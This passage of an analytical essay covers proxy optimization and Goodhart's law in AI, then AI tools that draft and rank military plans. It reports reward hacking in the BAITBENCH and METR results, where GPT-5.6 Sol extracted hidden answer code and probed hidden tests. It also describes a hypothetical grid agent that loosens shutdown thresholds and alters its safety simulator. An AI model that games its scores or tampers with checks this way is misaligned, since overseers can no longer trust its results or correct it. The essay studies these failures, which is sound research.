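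- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the guarantee fails without the first condition.

A change to the two-good example shows the effect of the second condition. Suppose *y* can fall below zero, as a bank balance can, and the true value is −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), so that each unit lost of either good lowers the true value by more than the one before. An even split is worth about −0.01. At *x* = 20 and *y* = −10, the true value is about −22,000, and the criterion is still improving.

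"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

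The theorem does not establish when the decline begins, and it assumes that the proxy never changes. NeurIPS's posted assessment of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about whether the results apply to real settings. The concern is fair, because few real systems optimize one fixed measure forever. But in the two-good example, the system can end up worse than it started even if time and harm are limited.

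### Why a longer search can find worse options

A criterion may also badly overrate a few options. If it does so for one option in a thousand, a comparison of four options, like the one in RAND's base study, has about a 0.4 per cent chance of including an overrated option. A search through the 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers that Paxson's team faced in 1950 would include about 400 of them. If the criterion overrates them by enough, one of them will rank first.

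El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treated the score being optimized as the true value plus an error. They distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form occurs depends on how common extreme errors are.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to cases where the error and the true value are related. If both follow bell curves and the true value varies more than the error, optimizing the score keeps improving the true value. For instance, if the two are independent and the true value has four times the variance of the error, each extra point on the score brings about 0.8 points of true value on average. They call this case benign, although among the very highest-scoring options the score is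 almost useless for telling which is better.

In the model's harmful case, extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, and large errors tend to go with low true values. The expected true value then falls toward zero as the required score rises. With one setting of the model, doubling the required score cuts the expected true value to a quarter. Optimizing a proxy doesn't always backfire, but a designer who sees only the scores can't easily tell which case applies.

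*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Drawing on economic research about employees who neglect the parts of a job their employer can't measure, it calls reward hacking a "structural inevitability" and predicts that the problem will worsen without limit as AI systems get more tools. The prediction assumes that the ways of doing a job badly multiply with each combination of tools, while designers add checks only one tool at a time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious, and points out that a single number can rank the options for a particular task perfectly. Hacking requires an error in the score and a search strong enough to exploit it.

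Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to measure how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make a fixed objective safe. They considered objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Their lower bound on the number of bits is

(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*e*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *e*))].

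Here *v* is the lowest value that counts as safe, *e* is roughly the value a capable system would produce by pursuing an unrelated goal, and *p* is the best chance the system has, on average, of bringing about any one outcome. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

That estimate seems too pessimistic, because the formula counts the bits needed to find any safe outcome, not to describe a particular one. If *v* is 0.5, *e* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The bound becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are far rarer than these numbers imply, or *p* is far smaller. The bound also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge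 this limitation and partly relax the assumption.

Their argument about patches is more persuasive, and close to Hitch's. They imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer can forbid both tricks after seeing them, but can't list every other trick in advance.

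### What the experiments found

Researchers had seen reward hacking in simpler systems for years. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes an earlier finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often achieved "higher proxy reward and lower true reward than less capable agents." Recent experiments test language models, which produce text, and agents built on them, which can also run programs and edit files.

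Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed of these in *BAITBENCH*. They gave seven agents small data-analysis problems and told them to get the best possible score on a public test. Each problem contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a second test the agents never saw. In one problem, the same users appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning to predict them. Looking up results would not work for new users. AI judges examined 1,258 runs and could see the scores from both tests.

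| Shortcut | Judged as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| The same users or devices in both sets of data | 82.5% |
| Near-copies of the test cases in the training data | 72.5% |
| No real pattern to learn, so only fitting the public answers could help | 16.3% |
| All runs | 57.1% |

The rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the rest, its rate was 46.8 per cent.

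Prasad and colleagues added a rule against such shortcuts to half of the runs, because an agent told only to raise a score has arguably done as it was told. The average rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and a 24-point drop for GPT-5.4 accounted for much of the change. In the runs that the judges agreed were hacking, six of the seven agents usually showed that they had recognized the problem. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it barely changed the rate (56.3 per cent with the request, 55.6 without).

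*BAITBENCH*'s rates also depend on what counts as hacking. In the problem with no real pattern, agents often read the test answers, but the judges were told not to count this if the final program did not use them. Even with that instruction, one judge found hacking in 11.7 per cent of these runs and the other in 21.0 per cent.

Another test produced much lower rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which looks for exploits by agents that use software tools, the rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two tests use different tasks and definitions of hacking, so the gap between 0 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 76 per cent for Opus 4.6 is not evidence of a change in the model. It is safer to compare models within one test. DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1-Zero that did not receive its extra reinforcement learning, had a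 rate of 0.6 per cent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this suggestive evidence about the effect of such training, which is a fair description because the comparison covers only one pair of models.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows the effect during training. Researchers trained a model for legal questions on a score that rewarded surface features of the text and did not penalize a failure to answer. The model learned the best policy under such a score, which is to avoid committing to an answer. Its score rose, but the share of responses in the required answer format fell by 79 percentage points, and accuracy fell with it. The few answers it still gave were slightly more accurate than before, so the model had probably not lost its legal knowledge.

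More training does not necessarily stop a model from optimizing the stand-in. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes simple grid-based games with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Models often did well on the reward and badly on the safety objective, and reinforcement learning did not correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They settled on a rewarding strategy early, before ever trying the safe one. In one game, a model did well on the hidden objective only because it had misunderstood the game.

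### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, got three very different results from the same runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of software task the model can complete half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, then fits a curve that predicts the model's success.

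GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer in one task, and used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests in another. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
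|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure. Under the most generous rule, it would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

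Counting cheating as failure estimates what the model will finish within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get past the scorer. Discarding the cheating attempts removes the tasks on which the model cheated most. METR (2026) had enlarged its test to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When METR discarded these attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval was more than five years of full-time work.

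METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI supplied those test scores and had the right to approve METR's post, though METR said this review did not change its conclusions. METR was right to publish all three figures, because a reader who saw only one would not have known how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

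### Remedies and their results

Designers can adopt a better measure, but it becomes another target if they train a system on it. The second test in *BAITBENCH* exposed the shortcuts because the agents could not optimize for it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a cycle in which a system exploits an evaluator, designers repair it, and further training adapts to the repair, much as Hitch's yacht builders adapted to each new handicap rule. METR had a similar worry about measures of misbehavior. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and said a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying because it might have learned to avoid detection.

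A designer can also limit how far the system optimizes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under familiar behavior. In a traffic simulator, faster average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as the cars behave like human drivers. When the researchers trained a few self-driving cars to maximize average speed, this relationship no longer held, and commutes were worse than under the original driving policy.

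Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the original policy. The penalty is λ√χ², where χ² measures how differently the new policy distributes its time among situations and actions. The theory sets λ in proportion to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the original policy. When *r* is 0.9, λ is less than half its value when *r* is 0.4. The method improved the true reward in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model from human preferences. They also considered adding constraints but objected, as Hitch might have, that this only moves the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints.

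Marklund and colleagues proved that some limited amount of optimization can be useful even when full optimization would be catastrophic, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". In the two-good example, the right place to stop is *x* = 5. But their proof shows only that a suitable limit and proxy exist, so a designer still has to find them without seeing the true value.

A third approach makes the system uncertain about its objective. Suppose the system isn't told whether the designer wants √*x* or √*y*, and it chooses the division that maximizes the smaller of the two. It will pick 5 and 5, which is also the best division when both goods matter. This works only because the possible objectives include √*y*.

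Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, applied this idea to every reward function with a given correlation to the proxy. They trained each system to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. Across five simulated settings, their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's, and its true reward was competitive. The worst-case results are limited evidence for the method, since it optimizes worst-case reward. In the traffic and pandemic settings, it also had higher average rewards over a wide range of other possible objectives, which is better evidence.

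Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the designer knows which features matter but not how much each one matters. It performed worse when the true reward included features the designer had not identified. Both versions need a value for the correlation, and the researchers knew of no principled way to choose it. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result, so the method still depends on a judgment about how far to trust the criterion.

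Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the proxy repeatedly. If the robot wastes nothing and the proxy includes the attributes that matter most at the moment, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. The person must update the proxy before the robot has moved too far. In the two-good example, someone who checked after every unit would stop at 5. Wohlstetter did something similar when he revised his criterion during the base study, but the robot must work slowly enough for people to react and must let them change its objective.

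### Where the comparison with RAND fails

A human analyst only makes recommendations, so the client can object before anything happens, as the Air Force did to Paxson's bomber, but a trained system may act on its own result. The grid agent in Marklund and colleagues' example would have changed the shutdown thresholds before anyone had seen a proposal. Software that only ranks military plans for a commander is closer to RAND's advisory role, provided the commander has the time and knowledge to reject the top plan.

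An AI system can also find options that nobody has thought of. RAND's analysts sometimes invented new options, as Hitch encouraged them to, but they knew what they had added, and every option on Paxson's list included a bomb and an airplane. Nobody at METR had listed "extract the hidden source code" as a way to complete a programming task. The analysts who used body counts in Vietnam did not inflate them, but an AI system's search for good solutions can also find ways to corrupt the score.

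AI researchers have one large advantage over RAND. Nobody could fight a nuclear war to check a criterion, but Prasad and colleagues had built their problems and knew the right answers, so they could compare the public score with the hidden one in more than a thousand runs. A company that asks an agent to write software or run a grid usually has no hidden score and must judge the work by measures it knows are incomplete.

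## AI systems that draft and rank military plans

Military staffs can't check whether they chose the best plan, because nobody finds out how the rejected plans would have gone. They choose by criteria that somebody set beforehand. In 2025 and 2026 the US military tested AI systems that do part of this work, and most of the results it has published are about speed.

### Scores and weights

American joint doctrine calls each candidate plan a course of action. The December 2020 edition of the Joint Chiefs' planning manual, JP 5-0, is public. A newer edition may exist, since current joint publications require a military access card (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025).

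Under the 2020 manual, a staff first screens the plans with five tests:

- adequate: the plan would accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance
- feasible: the force has the time, space and resources to carry it out
- acceptable: the likely result is worth the cost and risk
- distinguishable: the plan differs significantly from the others
- complete: it covers who does what, where, when, how and why

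The staff then wargames the plans that pass and compares them by evaluation criteria, such as speed or expected losses. It can make the comparison in words or in a table of scores, and it can give some criteria more weight than others. The staff recommends a plan, and the commander decides.

In this invented example, a higher score is better:

| | Speed | Own losses | Avoiding civilian harm | Total, equal weights | Total, speed doubled | Total, civilian harm doubled |
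|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Plan B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

If the weights on speed, own losses and civilian harm are *s*, *l* and *c*, plan A's lead over plan B is (3*s* + 2*l* + *c*) − (*s* + 2*l* + 3*c*), or 2(*s* − *c*). Plan A therefore ranks higher whenever speed has more weight than civilian harm, however small the difference. The weight on own losses has no effect because both plans score 2 on that criterion. Staff officers can estimate how fast each plan is and how many civilians it might kill, but whoever sets the weights makes a political choice about how much speed is worth a civilian's life.

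Scores can also hide how far apart the plans are. If the staff gives the better plan a 3 for civilian deaths and the worse plan a 1, the scores would be the same whether the worse plan killed two more civilians or 500 more.

Army Chemical Review (2016), a professional journal for soldiers, has a simpler example in which two plans are ranked first or second on two criteria and the lower total wins. Without weights, the plans tie at 3. Doubling the more important criterion makes one plan win by 4 to 5, and doubling the less important one makes the other win by the same margin. The journal calls the first version "correct weighting", which is fair if the commander has already said what matters most. It also warns against over-weighting, and one of its tables uses weights of 6, 3 and 2. Because 6 is more than 3 + 2, if there are only two plans, the one ranked first on the top criterion must win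 regardless of the other two criteria.

A screening test does not allow this kind of trade. Someone still has to choose a limit on civilian deaths, but if the staff treats that limit as part of "acceptable", it rejects any plan that exceeds the limit, however fast the plan is.

### Viable plans in under a minute

The US Air Force ran three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in 2025. In the second, in August, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The US Department of War reported that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people.

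This is about 300 solutions per problem. Software can reach that number with small variations, since ten departure times, six routes and five sets of supporting aircraft make 300 combinations. A staff applying the test of distinguishability might count them as two or three plans. The number of options is therefore a weak measure unless someone first removes the near-duplicates.

The department also said that, in one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options are invalid, and a commander has no quick way to tell which ones.

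In the third experiment, in September, six companies and an Air Force team tested tools that generate courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, Henley reports that AI systems generated plans in under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

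The Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) defines "viable" or "tactically valid". Both terms seem to mean something like passing the screening tests for feasible and adequate plans. If so, the Air Force measured how many plans passed screening, not how well the tools ranked those that passed. A tool could score 97 per cent on this measure even if, among the passing plans, it always recommended the one that would kill the most civilians.

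Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, said the systems took into account risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. He did not mention civilians or the danger of a wider war, though "risk" may include them. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Ohlund acknowledged to Breaking Defense that the comparison had limits. The organizers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of what the planners normally use. The comparison was also between the best tool's 97 per cent and a typical human result of 48 per cent, and the best human planners may have done much better.

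The humans and the software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages that included the commander's intent and tables of how well various weapons work. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and "translated all the narratives" so that its software could use them. If these narratives included the commander's intent, the company's engineers restated the objective before the software received it. A small change in wording at that stage could affect the resulting plans more than anything in the algorithm.

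None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force team's model of planning. A participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Using them as a foundation seems sensible, provided officers would notice what is missing.

### Thunderforge and a graded test of planning

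Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is meant to draft military plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action. Defense One (2025) reported that Scale AI would work with Anduril and Microsoft to supply the system to the Indo-Pacific and European commands for "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment." The program's leader, Bryce Goodman, argued on the unit's blog that military planning was too slow for modern warfare (Breaking Defense, 2025).

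Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. No results or scoring measures seem to be public. Somebody has to decide what counts as winning before plans can be ranked by wargaming them, and outsiders can't tell whether that depends on ground held, losses inflicted, time taken or whether a larger war is avoided.

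Researchers mostly from Scale AI have published a separate test of language models on an earlier stage of planning. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, graded twenty models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail items based on the 2020 edition of JP 5-0. Another language model then graded each brief with these weights:

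| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Critically important requirement met | +9 |
| Important requirement met | +5 |
| Slightly important requirement met | +2 |
| Detrimental move made | −5 |
| Critically detrimental move made | −9 |

A brief's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.574. No human score is available for comparison, because a planning team takes a week or more to write such a brief.

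The weights reflect judgments that planners could dispute. One crisis involves an operation to protect Cuban civilians. A brief earns 9 points for explaining how protecting them will weaken the regime's main source of strength, but only 5 for recognizing the tension between protecting civilians now and the plans for regime change that the President might order later. A planner who feared that a rescue would turn into an invasion might reverse those weights.

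The scoring rule also fails to do what the researchers intended. They define a critically detrimental move as one that "partial credit must not offset", but a brief can offset it by meeting one critically important requirement, or more than offset it by meeting two important ones. Rejecting any brief with such a move would prevent this, but few briefs would pass, since they averaged about two such moves each.

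A different criterion could also change which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth in requirements met. A commander who worried more about false statements than about unmet requirements might reasonably prefer it to the overall winner.

Four trained planners checked 190 of the grades and split evenly on 26 of them. The AI grader agreed with the majority on 92 per cent of the slightly important items but only 64 per cent of the critically detrimental ones. Each of these two categories had fewer than 25 items, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to confusing wording. Still, it is worrying that the grading was least reliable on the worst mistakes.

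The models did best on facts stated in a single document, meeting 58 per cent of those requirements, and worst on judgments they had to infer, meeting 33 per cent. They were especially weak at identifying the information a commander would need (31 per cent) and the decisions he would face (38 per cent), the parts of a brief that would warn him he had a choice to make. At least six in ten of the missed requirements were omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent document.

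### A squad that scored well without fighting

The clearest published example of a planning criterion going wrong comes from a small Army prototype. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, used reinforcement learning to find a plan for a squad of about ten soldiers attacking an enemy squad of the same size. The simulated battle took place in a mock village at Fort Irwin, California, and the squad's mission was to destroy the enemy. Corbett, of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, set these rewards:

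| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each own soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that moves the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that moves it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

If the squad kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own soldiers, it earns 5 + 4.5 − 4.5, or 5 points, which counts as a success under this reward. Many commanders would not call that a success unless the objective was extremely important. The reward also has no entry for civilians, although the battle is in a village.

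Corbett trained the system five times with different settings. The three highest-scoring versions averaged 7.75, 8.20 and 8.66 points, with no enemy deaths and no losses. The only version with any enemy deaths scored 2.04. Corbett had removed the points for individual deaths from that version, but restoring them would add at most 4.5 points, too few to reach the top three.

If nobody dies, a squad can earn points in this table only by moving closer to the enemy. An average of 8.20 then requires at least 4,100 moves toward the enemy out of the 5,000 decisions allowed. A squad that approached for the whole exercise could earn 10 points, slightly more than the 9.5 for destroying the enemy without losing anyone. Corbett writes that he also penalized each step to encourage speed, but his table of rewards omits that penalty.

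Corbett thinks the system settled on a fairly good route too early and never found a better one. He may be right. The training gave less value to distant rewards, so a victory within reach should still have been worth more than many small steps. Whatever the cause, an officer who saw only the scores would have chosen a version that never attacked. Corbett found the problem because he also reported the deaths on each side, which are much closer to the purpose of the mission.

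All five versions finished within the six hours he allowed for planning. He now proposes to start training from the squad leader's own plan, using either a method that imitates the plan or one that also uses the mission rewards. He has not yet tested either. Imitation would leave more of the criterion to the leader, but only the part the plan already expresses.

### Where to look for the criterion

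Someone other than the person who types the request may supply part of the criterion. The Army Research Laboratory's COA-GPT, for example, uses a language model to produce courses of action from mission information that a commander enters as text or images. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* explains that the system also receives military doctrine with the request, so whoever selects the doctrine helps set the criterion. The laboratory's main aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

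The simulator also affects how plans are ranked. The soldiers in AGAMOTTO can't enter buildings, take cover in them or send scouts ahead, so a plan that depends on any of these will look worse than it is. If a simulated battle ends when the enemy squad is dead, a plan gets no credit for keeping enough soldiers alive to hold the village afterward.

A language model also has defaults from its training. If the request doesn't mention civilians, the model will still give them some weight, but nobody in the headquarters will have chosen that weight. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) used simulated conflicts to test commercial models from three companies with Pentagon contracts, and argued that the risks it found could plausibly persist in versions retrained for military use.

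Some defaults are easier to see, such as a provider's content filter. In MA-Bench, the filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about one crisis and four of its five about another. A staff that relied on this model would have had no complete brief for the first crisis because of the provider's safety policy. The policy may be justified, but the commander should know about it before the crisis.

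The table lists the places where a criterion can enter and a check for each:

| Place | Who usually sets it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and briefing documents | The staff, or engineers who prepare the documents | Ask again with a different priority |
| Simulator's rules and victory condition | The simulator's builders | Replay the plans with another condition |
| Training reward | The system's developers | Compare the score with the mission's result, then retrain with another reward |
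| Graders' list of requirements | The experts who wrote it | Recalculate with other weights |
| Model's defaults | The company that trained it | Run another company's model |

These checks take very different amounts of time. A staff can change the weights on a finished table in seconds. Retraining Corbett's system took between two and a half and four hours, so a squad leader with six hours could try one or at most two rewards.

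A different model may have the same defaults, so agreement between two models is only weak evidence that the plan is good. Checking the plan against the purpose of the operation is more important. For the disabled ship in the Air Force experiment, a viable plan protects the ship. But the higher aim might be to avoid a war over it, and a commander who knew that might prefer towing the ship away slowly to surrounding it with fighters.

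### Time to object

AI could make criteria much easier to debate. Once a system has estimated each plan's speed, losses and civilian deaths, it can rank the plans under hundreds of sets of weights and show which weights change the top-ranked plan. For the two invented plans, the commander's choice would depend only on whether speed matters more to him than civilian harm. A human staff could do the same analysis, but would rarely have time to estimate the effects of more than a few plans.

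Written rewards and rubrics are also more exact than most officers' explanations of their own judgment. Anyone who reads Corbett's table can work out that it allows nine deaths for a victory. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released their documents, requirements, briefs and grades, so a critic can change the 9 and the 5 in the Cuban example and see which models gain. Enthoven and Smith asked for this kind of openness in McNamara's Pentagon, where secrecy often prevented it.

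But the military is developing these systems mainly for speed, which can leave no time to use any of this. Twenty problems in an hour leave three minutes for each. With 300 solutions per problem, a commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to review all 6,000. In practice he will see the few that the software ranks highest, so the ranking criterion will largely determine his choice. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, an officer stressed the need for "a human to decide this is the right thing to do." That safeguard is weaker if the human never sees most of the plans.

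Congress, the Navy and McNamara argued about nuclear carriers for more than two years, and the Navy produced a rival study. Nobody outside the headquarters can challenge a plan that way in three minutes. Officials who want to influence how the system ranks plans would have to set the weights on its criteria when the military buys or trains it, before they know what operation it will plan. Weights that suit the defense of an airfield could be badly wrong for an attack on a city.

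An error in the weights is more serious when many staffs use the same system. Ten human staffs will probably value civilian lives somewhat differently, and a commander can notice when their plans disagree. If all ten use the same system with the same settings, they may repeat the same judgment in every plan.

The optimistic case is about what the software could do, but the published DASH results mostly cover its speed and the number of plans it produced. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how the plans would rank under a second set of priorities. The Air Force could test this in a later experiment with little extra work, by running each tool twice to get its best plan and doubling the weight on civilian harm the second time.

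Faster planning can leave time for such a check. If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, the staff has 18 minutes to change the weights and argue about the result. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, hoped that AI would free time for "the human aspects of warfare." Whether it does will depend on commanders, who will be tempted to use the 18 minutes to act before the enemy does.
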